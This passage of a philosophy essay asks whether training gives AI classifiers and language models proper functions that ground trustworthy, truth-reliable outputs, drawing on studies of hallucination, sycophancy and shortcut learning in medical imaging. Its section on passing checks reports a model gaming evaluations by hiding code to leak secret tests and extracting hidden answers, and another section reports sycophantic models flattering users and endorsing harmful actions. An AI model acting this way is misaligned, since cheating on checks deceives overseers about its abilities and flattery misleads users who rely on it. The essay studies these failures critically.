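Selection is easier to find in what developers do with the results of training. They usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Suppose they test three checkpoints on 1,000 scans kept out of training, and the checkpoints classify 921, 948 and 935 correctly. The developers keep the second and delete the others. The second checkpoint still exists because it classified scans better than the other two did, which is what Garson's theory requires.

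Hospitals also select classifiers by trying competing products, keeping the ones that find tumours and cancelling the rest. Each new customer receives an exact copy of the classifier's parameters, so a successful classifier gets copied more often than an unsuccessful one. Developers may also start training a new version from the parameters of an old one that worked well. These processes involve variation, inheritance and differences in success, so they seem to be enough to give a classifier a function even on the older theory, which requires reproduction.

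Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more cautious. They think it is widely accepted that large models go through something like learning, but less clear that they go through the relevant kind of selection. They suggest that developers' many choices might count as selection as much as they do for other artefacts. Whether they count depends on why developers make them. When a developer keeps a design because it did well in tests, its past effects explain why it is still there, whereas choosing a design because she expects it to work is planning.

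A new classifier might also get a derived function before it has a track record. Graham thinks this happens with a skill learned on the first attempt. Developers keep using a training method because it has produced good classifiers, so the method may have a function that it can pass on to new ones, though even a good method can produce a bad classifier. Butlin similarly holds that learning methods have functions themselves, and that this should make us more confident that there are standards for what they produce.

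### Who benefits?

The three-clause definition also requires a benefit, and nothing seems to be good or bad for a classifier. A lower penalty doesn't benefit it, just as a dam doesn't benefit a clay crystal. The requirement excludes cases like Christopher Boorse's example, which Butlin cites, of a gas hose with a leak that persists because the escaping gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak has no function, although its effects explain why it persists. Shea lists the processes that produce functions, including learning, rather than looking for a general condition that would exclude such cases.

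In Graham's definition, the benefit goes to the system that contains the item with the function. A hospital could be such a system. The classifier is part of its diagnostic work and helps it treat patients by finding tumours, and the hospital keeps the classifier for that reason. The organizational theory would also require the hospital to maintain itself through the activity of its parts. It may be able to meet this requirement, since Graham allows that a whole society might qualify. A patient fits the definition less well, because the classifier isn't part of the patient.

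A benefit is harder to find during training itself. The scans are old, so a correct answer about one doesn't help the person who was scanned. The developers get what they want as the penalty falls, and Graham counts getting what he wanted among the benefits of learning to tie his shoes. But the training program would adjust the parameters the same way if nobody wanted anything. The final parameters are there because they lowered the penalty, whether or not that benefited anyone.

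A defender of the analogy could reply that a child's brain doesn't detect benefit directly either. It responds to a reward signal that evolution kept because it usually accompanied something good for the child. A penalty can have a similar history if developers keep using it because it has produced useful models. But when developers first train a model on a new penalty, they can only hope that lowering it will be useful.

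| Process | Theory requiring reproduction | Garson's theory | Organizational theory | Three-clause definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters | Not satisfied | Satisfied only if the connections count as a population | Not satisfied | Doubtful, because the feedback comes from a penalty |
| Developers keep the best checkpoint | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied if the developers are the containing system and benefit |
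| Hospitals keep the best product | Satisfied if success leads to more copies | Satisfied | Satisfied if the hospital maintains itself in the required way | Satisfied, with the hospital as the containing system |
| New versions inherit parameters from successful ones | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied by inheritance alone | Satisfied if a benefit to the containing system explains the inheritance |

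If the benefit goes to the hospital, the function may be only for the hospital. Graham requires a process to have its function for the believer, which is why he excludes the man with the implanted temperature device. He also excludes an alien's belief-forming organ grafted onto a human brain.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, allow more kinds of beneficiary. Knives benefited our ancestors by cutting things, and this helps to explain why there are still knives. So cutting is an etiological function of knives, even though a knife isn't part of its user. This seems reasonable. If a farmer found a clay dam useful and kept it in repair, we would naturally say the dam was now for holding back the stream. On this view, the classifier can get its function from anyone who keeps it because it finds tumours.

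### Trustworthiness and obligations

The knife is part of a theory of trustworthy AI. Companies and governments have published many lists of properties that trustworthy AI should have, such as safety, fairness and explainability. Simion and Kelp complain that the lists don't explain why these properties belong together, or how being trustworthy differs from being merely reliable. They argue that, for AI, the difference can't be the good will or good character that some philosophers look for in the person we trust, because a self-driving car can be more or less trustworthy whether or not it has a will or a character.

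Simion and Kelp also consider Katherine Hawley's view that being trustworthy means avoiding commitments that one won't fulfil. An AI system doesn't literally commit itself to anything, but one might say that its design commits it to working in a certain way. They reply with the example of a badly designed cancer-diagnosis system that can't recognise the simplest and most common tumours. In a worse version, a line in the design makes the system crash whenever it encounters such a tumour. Both systems do exactly what their designs specify, so if the design were the only standard, they would be as trustworthy as a system that recognises common tumours, which is plainly wrong.

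On their own account, trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. A system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to fulfil its obligations to do that task, and less trustworthy the further it falls short. Whether the system can correctly be called "trustworthy" without qualification depends on the context, which determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition must be.

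Simion and Kelp hold that an AI system's obligations come from its functions, which can be design functions, etiological functions or both. Each kind sets its own standard of proper functioning. A knife meets the design standard when it works as its designer intended, and the etiological standard when it works in a way that reliably leads to cutting in normal conditions. If the two standards conflict, the etiological one overrides the other. For example, diagnostic systems as a type continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so one that is badly designed and fails to recognise them is malfunctioning even though it follows its design.

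The account also explains why different systems need different properties. A system that scores people's creditworthiness may have to be explainable, because people who can't get a mortgage need to know how to improve their score, but a diagnostic system may not have to be explainable to patients, who would often learn little from an explanation of how it works. J. Adam Carter accepts the account for diagnostic systems, whose etiological function is to represent something correctly, but objects that it doesn't extend straightforwardly to systems whose etiological functions aren't representational.

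### Why should etiological functions override design functions?

Simion and Kelp say that "reliable function fulfilment comes first in functional items", and that only proper functioning in the etiological sense delivers it. They add that designers tend to adopt more reliable ways of working when they discover them. This is probably true, but it is a prediction about designers and doesn't show which standard a system ought to meet before its designers have adopted a more reliable way of working.

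Their reason works well when both functions have the same purpose. If a knife's designer wanted it to cut but chose a shape that cuts badly, the etiological standard takes precedence because a shape that cuts well would serve her purpose better.

Giving etiological functions priority works less well when the designers' purpose differs from the reason a system is kept. Suppose a classifier was designed to find tumours, but a hospital keeps it because its many false alarms bring in revenue from follow-up tests. If etiological standards always override design standards, the overriding standard for the classifier is whether it raises income, and its false alarms help it do so. Meeting that standard can't be what makes a diagnostic system trustworthy. The claim that reliable fulfilment comes first doesn't settle which function the system should reliably fulfil, so the priority of etiological functions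 seems to be an assumption in cases like this.

Simion and Kelp could answer that the relevant function belongs to diagnostic systems in general, which persist because they find tumours, and not to this one hospital's copy. But the function of a wider type isn't always the right standard either. Suppose a specialist clinic orders a classifier that detects only a rare tumour, because another program already handles the common ones. The classifier misses common tumours by design, yet it doesn't seem to be malfunctioning or untrustworthy.

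We may not need an etiological explanation of why the badly designed system is defective. Graham, contrasting design functions with etiological ones, points out that a designer's purpose is different from her plan. If the developers wanted the system to find tumours and drew up a bad plan, it follows their plan but fails to achieve their purpose, which is enough to call it defective. The version with the deliberate crash is harder, because its designer may have wanted it to fail. In that case, its users' purposes seem to provide the right standard.

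### What has the function?

Simion and Kelp attribute etiological functions to artefacts as members of types. They have to do this for the badly designed system, which has never recognised a common tumour and so has no past successes of its own. The approach works well for malformed hearts, which belong by descent to the same type as working hearts.

A classifier from a new firm may not descend from any earlier one. If it counts as a diagnostic system only because its makers intended it to diagnose, their intention already determines its purpose. Saying that it also has an etiological function would then add only that other systems with the same purpose have succeeded.

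Diagnostic systems also work in different ways. One might examine the texture of a scan, while another compares it with an earlier scan of the same patient. So no single way of working could count as normal functioning, in Graham's sense, for all of them. Simion and Kelp's standard avoids this difficulty because it accepts any way of working that reliably leads to success in normal conditions. But under that standard, we have to find out whether a new classifier is reliable before we can say that it functions properly, because its membership of a successful type only establishes what it ought to do.

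A model, meaning one fixed set of parameters, has a definite way of working. So does a version of a product, which includes the model, the software that prepares the scans and the threshold for flagging them. The model and the product can have different records. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 will usually make the product find more tumours and raise more false alarms, although the model's probabilities stay the same. A record of correct flags therefore belongs to the product at one threshold. For an argument like Graham's, the best candidate for having a proper function seems to be a model or product version that people have kept because of its own successes.

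States inside a model can also have functions. Butlin discusses AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. After some training, a pattern of activity in the network might correlate with pictures of pandas. Connections from this pattern to the answer "panda" tend to survive training because they produce correct answers. Butlin concludes that AlexNet has functional features and performs the function of classifying images, but has no goals. He thinks a system has goals only if its training was sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs, as in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards over a series of actions. On this view, a tumour classifier could have a function without having goals.

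### Does training fix what internal states represent?

Philosophers have mostly discussed the functions of trained models to explain what their internal states represent. A state that represents a tumour must be capable of error, for example by occurring when there is no tumour. Many theories explain how such errors are possible by saying that the state has the function of carrying information about tumours and fails to perform it in these cases.

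Training might give a model's states functions that concern the world, or only functions that concern the data. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it might serve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Similarly, the tumour classifier's proximate function would be to predict the recorded label, and its ultimate function would be to detect tumours. If 500 of the 50,000 labels are wrong, training rewards the classifier for predicting the wrong label on those scans. So the feedback depends on tumours only through the labels.

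Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can acquire ultimate functions when people rate the models' answers partly for truthfulness and further training uses those ratings. Answers that match the facts then tend to earn higher rewards, which gives the model a function of producing true statements. They also suggest that a model can acquire a temporary function from a few worked examples in a prompt, such as matching colour words to numerical colour codes. The examples don't change the model's parameters, but they set a standard that its next answers can fail to meet. It is less clear that this second case satisfies the three-clause definition, since nothing has to persist as a result of the answers benefiting anybody.

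Even if these arguments succeed, they don't show that a model has the function that Graham's lowest grade of justification requires, which is to form true beliefs reliably. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have the kind of function these arguments support whether or not it is accurate. They draw a comparison with animals that often represent a predator when none is there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator. They want to explain how a state can be about the world, and a state can be about predators even if it is usually wrong.

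A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, rejects the appeal to training history. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives things their meanings.) The abstract proposes that a system has a "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions would therefore have the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting tokens.

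The abstract reports Hurshman's (2024) objection that engineers don't know what most parts of a large neural network do, so it is hard to see how their intentions could give those parts functions. *Doing without etiological functions* replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted the concrete to survive in the sea, so forming plates was a function of the minerals. In the same way, a part of a network can have a function because of what it contributes to the job people give the whole network.

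The main argument for deployment functions is that they suit researchers who study the insides of models. These researchers usually want to predict failures and make models more useful, so they care about what a part does for the model's present task. For example, a hospital might use the tumour classifier to measure how fast tumours grow, though nobody trained it for that. An engineer who wants to know why the measurements are wrong needs to know what the classifier's parts contribute to measuring. The argument is persuasive for this kind of research, but a theory of justification needs something else from functions.

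### What a design function leaves out

Graham infers from a thing's normal functioning that it is reliable in normal conditions. This inference fails for a product that has only a design function, because a design function, unlike an etiological one, doesn't guarantee a record of success.

Suppose a firm wants a classifier that finds very small tumours, but its scans are too coarse to show them. Of its 10,000 training scans, 100 came from patients with such a tumour. Since nothing in the images distinguishes these patients from the others, training can do no better than give every scan a tumour probability of about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier never flags anything. It is right about 9,900 scans and misses all 100 tumours. It works as the firm built it to, on the scans the firm intended it for, and its design function is still to find tumours. But it can't have the etiological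 function of finding tumours, because it has never found one.

Deployment functions have the same limitation. A hospital that starts using this product to find small tumours gives it that function on the first day, but the product still won't find any.

Just as Plantinga requires a good design plan, a developer could require that a classifier pass a test on held-out scans before anyone relies on it. This would be sensible, but the evidence of reliability would come from the test, and we would use the design function only to decide what to test for.

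It would also be harder to credit a classifier for past success in the way Graham credits Vicki's perceptual system. A classifier with only a design function can keep working as intended after a hospital changes its scanners, but working that way may never have produced correct outputs anywhere.

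## Are language models selected for true outputs?

Developers train a tumour classifier to give accurate answers, so it is a favourable case for the view that training can produce a proper function. J. Adam Carter objected in 2023 that many AI systems are optimised for something other than accuracy. In his view, YouTube's recommender system was optimised for how long people keep watching, and ChatGPT was optimised for fluent conversation, even where fluency conflicts with accuracy.

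Simion and Kelp base an AI system's trustworthiness on obligations that come from its functions. Carter objects that this view faces a dilemma about which functions create these obligations. One option is that only representational functions do, meaning functions of getting something right about the world, such as identifying tumours or faces. If so, AlphaCode, which Google DeepMind optimised to write useful programs, can't be trustworthy however well it works, and the theory gives no way to distinguish it from a recommender that spreads conspiracy theories. But if all functions create obligations, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even by spreading conspiracy theories.

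In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept that functions of every kind count, but reply that trustworthiness is relative to a task. The recommender may be perfectly trustworthy at keeping people watching, but it isn't trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, because that isn't its function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered. He is a trustworthy gang member, though what he does is abhorrent. Moral norms apply to the people who use or modify the recommender, and may require them not to use it at all.

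Kelp and Simion also reject an alternative from Rune Nyrup, who shares Carter's worry. Nyrup derives an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practices it takes part in. Kelp and Simion reply that factory machines have also taken over human roles in a social practice, and it is implausible that moral norms apply to them.

Kelp and Simion's reply is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who reads a chatbot's answers for information. If ChatGPT's only function were to converse fluently, it could be perfectly trustworthy at that without giving anyone a reason to believe what it says. Kelp and Simion don't discuss ChatGPT, and whether it has any other function depends on what its training rewards.

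Carter's description of that training is at best incomplete. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company considers when it sets rewards for ChatGPT's models, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published guidelines, and whether users like them. Carter is still right that other aims can outweigh accuracy, though users' approval now seems to be the stronger competitor.

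### What predicting text rewards

In the first stage of training, a language model's penalty depends on what somebody wrote next, whether or not it was true. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical paper on false outputs, uses a framework in which a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. If a model learned from Wikipedia, the framework counts its statement as false if and only if Wikipedia doesn't contain it. This definition is a simplification made for the proofs, but it fits the first stage well, because that stage doesn't check the text against the world.

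A model trained to predict text still produces many true statements, because people often write them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday. But they argue that training a model to predict text would produce errors even if every training document were true. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Plausible falsehoods like these are commonly called hallucinations.

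Suppose the training documents always give a date after the words "Mia's birthday is", and nothing the model has learned so far indicates which date. The model does best by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, for a penalty of about 5.9. If it gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 and divided the rest equally among the dates, the penalty would be about 10.5. Training therefore favours spreading probability over the dates, and a program that then picks one will nearly always print the wrong birthday.

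Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing writing with a yes-or-no task. The task is to sort statements into valid ones and errors, where half the cases are valid and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can do this task if we treat it as accepting a statement whenever its probability for the statement exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's own rate of errors when it writes, err, then satisfies

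err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err_sort is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text. It is normally small after this stage, because otherwise the model could lower its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities. Suppose a model sorts 10 per cent of statements about birthdays wrongly, |V|/|E| is about 0.003 and δ is 0.01. Then at least about 19 per cent of its own statements about birthdays will be false.

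For facts that follow no pattern, the theory also predicts roughly how common errors will be. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A program could avoid hallucinating by answering only the questions covered by a database and a calculator and otherwise printing "I don't know", but it would predict ordinary text very poorly.

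A tumour classifier also learns from records and not directly from tumours, but doctors label scans to record which patients have tumours. People write novels, jokes and propaganda as well as encyclopaedias, and the penalty treats all of them alike. At this stage, the best-supported function is matching text. Truth helps to explain the result only where writers have often, and mostly, told the truth.

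### What people's ratings reward

Later training can reward truth more directly, at least where the raters of the model's responses recognise it. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses various reward signals to rate responses and trains the model to make the higher-rated kinds more likely. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which similar methods reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

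In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

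Users' approval also affected which finished model OpenAI released. Before the release, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the results of its standard tests were generally good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It had tests for hallucination, but used them more to track progress than to block releases.

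OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after starting its release, and promised to treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. Withdrawing a model is also a form of selection, so if developers consistently remove models that mislead people, truthfulness will help to explain why the remaining ones are still in use. But OpenAI withdrew this update because of its effect on users, and inaccuracy was only part of that effect.

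The best recent measurement of sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models and measured how often a response explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out responses that took no clear position. The prompts came from three collections:

- On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers approved 39 per cent of the time. The models' average rate was 48 per cent higher, apparently meaning percentage points.
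- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models approved of the writer's actions 51 per cent of the time.
- On 6,560 descriptions of actions such as deceiving somebody or breaking the law, they approved 47 per cent of the time.

The models belonged to the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so later models may have different rates.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit readers had blamed in a dispute, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic replies raised participants' ratings of how right they were by 25 to 62 per cent, and lowered their willingness to repair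 the relationship by 10 to 28 per cent. Participants also rated these replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The quality ratings matter most for what training selects. If people like these participants supply the rewards, training will favour agreement over criticism, and the raters may sincerely believe they are rewarding honesty. This is an inference, since Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' ratings, but the GPT-4o update is a real case that fits it. The study is weaker evidence about factual questions, because a date is easier to check than whether someone behaved badly in a quarrel, and raters may reward accuracy much more when they can look up the answer.

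### Answers that a program can check

When a program can check the answer to a question, developers can avoid relying on people's opinions. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a mathematical problem, and three reach the stored answer. The program gives those three a reward of 1 and the others a reward of 0, and training makes solutions like the three more likely. For code, the program can run tests instead. This is much like the chicken-sexer's trainer correcting her mistakes, and it is the part of training that most clearly rewards being right.

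But developers can reward right answers without rewarding reliability. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, make this point about the tests that developers use to compare models. Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

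They propose that tests penalise errors and state the penalty in the instructions. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75 per cent the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 at this point, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess at 30 per cent confidence now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so abstaining is better. An answer at 80 per cent confidence earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so answering is better.

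How a test is scored can change which model a developer keeps. Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both answer 60 questions correctly, and either would have a 30 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One abstains on those 40 and the other guesses.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if errors cost 3 points | Share of answers that are true |
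|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Guessing | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | −12 | 72% |

Developers who use ordinary scoring will keep the guessing model because it gives more true answers than the cautious model, even though a smaller share of its answers are true. That difference matters because Graham's lowest grade of justification requires a process whose function is to form true beliefs reliably. The guessing model persists because of its 72 right answers, much as an animal's habit of fearing every rustle can persist because of the few times a predator is there. With a penalty of 3 points, the developers would keep the cautious model instead, partly because it is reliable.

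Kalai and colleagues discuss tests, but the same arithmetic applies to any training reward that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Such a reward does the most damage on obscure or very hard questions. If training raises a model's success rate on a type of problem from 30 to 99 per cent, it hardly matters whether the model guesses or abstains on the remaining 1 per cent.

### Passing a check without doing the task

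A program can also give a reward for the wrong reason. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

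METR's estimate depends heavily on how it scores these attempts. If they count as failures, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

We would expect such behaviour if training had rewarded passing checks by any available means. But METR tested the finished model and didn't trace the behaviour to particular rewards, and it notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. The case is therefore only suggestive evidence about training.

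A correct output can come from the wrong kind of process. A model that copies the expected answer from hidden code is reliably right whenever it can access that code. But a user with a new problem has no hidden answer for it to copy. If training rewarded copying, the method's past success would depend on a condition that is missing when people need the model's help.

### A function of truth or of satisfying a judge?

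One might conclude that a language model's only function is to satisfy a judge, meaning whatever assigns the reward or penalty. In the first stage of training the judge is the next token in the text, and later it is a rater or a program. This hypothesis explains flattery and cheating more easily than the hypothesis that models have a general function of telling the truth.

But it would also prove too much, since the chicken-sexer learned through her trainer's approval and a child learns many things from praise, yet we don't conclude that all their skills are merely for pleasing people. On Graham's three-clause definition, a skill's function depends on why the feedback was favourable and whether anyone benefited. The trainer approved of the chicken-sexer's answers because they were right. Similarly, if a model's solutions pass a check because they are correct, and people keep the model because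 correct solutions are useful, then correctness helps to explain why the model persists. But if a rater approves of a reply because it is flattering, correctness does not explain the approval.

A model could have a function of producing truths for some kinds of output and of pleasing people for others. This fits the evidence better than either a general truth function or a general function of satisfying judges. The truth function would then depend on which answers someone or something actually checked, not on which answers could be checked. The population of a town is easy to check, but if no rater looked it up, a plausible wrong number may have earned the same reward as the right one.

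A model's outputs can reasonably be divided into kinds even though one set of parameters produces all of them. Philosophers assess perception and wishful thinking separately, and one human brain produces both. The difficulty for models is practical. We can usually tell whether a person is looking at a goat or merely hoping to see one, but it is hard to know whether a model reached an answer by a method that training rewarded for being accurate.

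Such methods might also work on problems other than those on which training rewarded them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. This method works for any word, so a model that had learned it from checked examples could use it on words that no program had checked. Kalai and colleagues don't establish which part of training produced the method. It is also uncertain how many other kinds of question can be answered this way, because no similar procedure can work out a stranger's birthday.

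### Which outputs could qualify

Solutions to mathematical and programming problems are the strongest candidates for outputs whose function is to be reliably true or correct. They qualify only if the model mostly solved its training problems instead of exploiting flaws in how its answers were checked, and only for the kinds of problem that it usually gets right when it answers. If a model confidently answers every very hard problem but gets only 40 per cent right, training may well have kept its method because of those correct answers. Its answers to such problems still don't qualify, because the method hasn't produced correct answers reliably.

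Well-known facts could qualify too, though the case is less direct. Many documents repeat them, raters can easily recognise or check them, and tests with known answers often include them. All these sources of feedback favour the same answer, largely because it is true. A fact that appears in a single obituary, such as a date of birth, has none of these advantages. The first stage of training rewards a model for treating many dates as possible, later training may never check the answer, and ordinary scoring favours guessing. A model's statement about such a fact may be true, but it doesn't come from a process that persisted because it reliably got such facts right.

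Judgements about the user's conduct seem to be the weakest candidates for outputs selected for truth, at least in models like those Cheng and colleagues tested. Raters often reward approval in these cases, so a model's approval is no sign that the user was in the right. Disapproval may be more informative because it goes against the reward, but that doesn't make accuracy its function.

Training might select for accurate probabilities even where it doesn't select for true answers. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that, before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often its answers were right. They argue that the penalty on predicting text naturally produces such a match, but that reinforcement learning can disturb it. If the match holds, dates to which a model gives a probability of 0.3 will be right about 30 per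 cent of the time, so the probability is useful to know even when the date is wrong. But someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday usually sees only the date, without its probability.

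## What are the normal conditions of a trained model, and how does it fare outside them?

Training can favour right answers only on the cases the training program uses. If we extend Graham's historical definition of normal conditions from animals to trained models, a model's normal conditions are the ones that explain why training and the developers' later choices favoured its parameters. For a tumour classifier, they include the patients scanned for the training data, the scanners used, the software that prepared the images, and the share of patients who had tumours.

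A trained model's normal conditions can also include things that nobody noticed. Developers may want a classifier to respond to lungs, but if a letter printed in the corner of an X-ray helps to predict the diagnosis, training will favour parameters that respond to the letter. Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

### Classifiers that recognise the hospital

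*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. According to the labels, pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, but only 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0 per cent of those from a network in Indiana.

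They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861 on a test that pooled the two sources, because about 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80 per cent of those without it came from NIH.

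A classifier trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from both places combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone, 0.733 on the NIH ones alone, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The combined score seems to have been high partly because the classifier could tell the two hospitals apart. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of their X-rays.

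Zech and colleagues also tested this explanation directly. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals it was trained on. When it was about ten times as common at one as at the other, the classifier's score at those hospitals rose, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana.

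Many early COVID-19 classifiers learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that classifiers trained this way lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

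DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find out which cues mattered. Radiographers place a marker on an X-ray to show the patient's left or right side, and the style of marker differed between the sources. Giving an image a marker typical of the positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers had a bigger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because the two sources tended to show patients in different positions.

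*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast helped to separate positive from negative images in one popular COVID-19 X-ray collection, assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) audited eight systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a particular abnormality is present. The researchers kept each question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should stay the same if the new X-ray has the same label and change if it has the opposite label.

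Four systems kept between 74 and 82 per cent of their correct answers after the first kind of swap, but changed only 48 to 60 per cent after the second. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. On the full set of 2,548 questions, a language model that received no images got 55.3 per cent right and beat two of the systems that did. These results show that a system's accuracy can hide how little its answers depend on the image. They don't identify a particular shortcut, since a system may also keep its old answer because it misreads the new X-ray.

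A model can also detect a marker without relying on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a network trained on ordinary photographs. It had 144 attention heads, which move information between parts of an image. One head focused on the top-left corner in 62 per cent of 200 chest X-rays, apparently because of text there, and further training on X-rays barely changed this. But switching off the same head in a chest X-ray classifier changed only 5 per cent of its diagnoses, and the changes were no more common for the X-rays with the corner text.

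Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but their result is equally compatible with the classifier making little use of the text. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the more general point that a model's internal features can reveal which hospital an image came from without the model using a shortcut. This matters for the historical definition, under which a cue is part of a model's normal conditions only if it helps explain the model's success.

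### Is the classifier malfunctioning?

Suppose a firm trains a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from two hospitals. Eastside treats many severely ill patients and prints an "E" in the corner of its X-rays. Westside treats few and prints a "W". After training, the classifier gives higher scores to X-rays with an "E". The firm then sells the classifier to Northside, which prints no letter on its X-rays, and the classifier performs badly there.

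On the historical definition, the classifier is functioning normally at Northside, because responding to the letter is part of how it worked when it acquired its function. But the link between the letter and pneumonia helps explain its past success, so Northside is an abnormal condition for it, just as the clouded lake is for the otters, whose eyes work as well as ever. A damaged file that altered some of the parameters, for example, would be a malfunction.

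A doctor at Northside would probably still call the classifier faulty, because it doesn't do what the hospital bought it for. The historical verdict is compatible with her complaint and helps explain it. An engineer who looks for a broken part won't find one, and restoring the original parameters won't help.

This verdict depends on which theory of functions we use. Every X-ray from Eastside has an "E", so the letter can't help a doctor there tell which patients have pneumonia. At most, it raises all of Eastside's scores to reflect the hospital's many cases. The letter mainly helps to rank X-rays pooled from different hospitals, which no doctor has to do. Zech and colleagues' classifier likewise performed much better on pooled X-rays than on those from either hospital alone.

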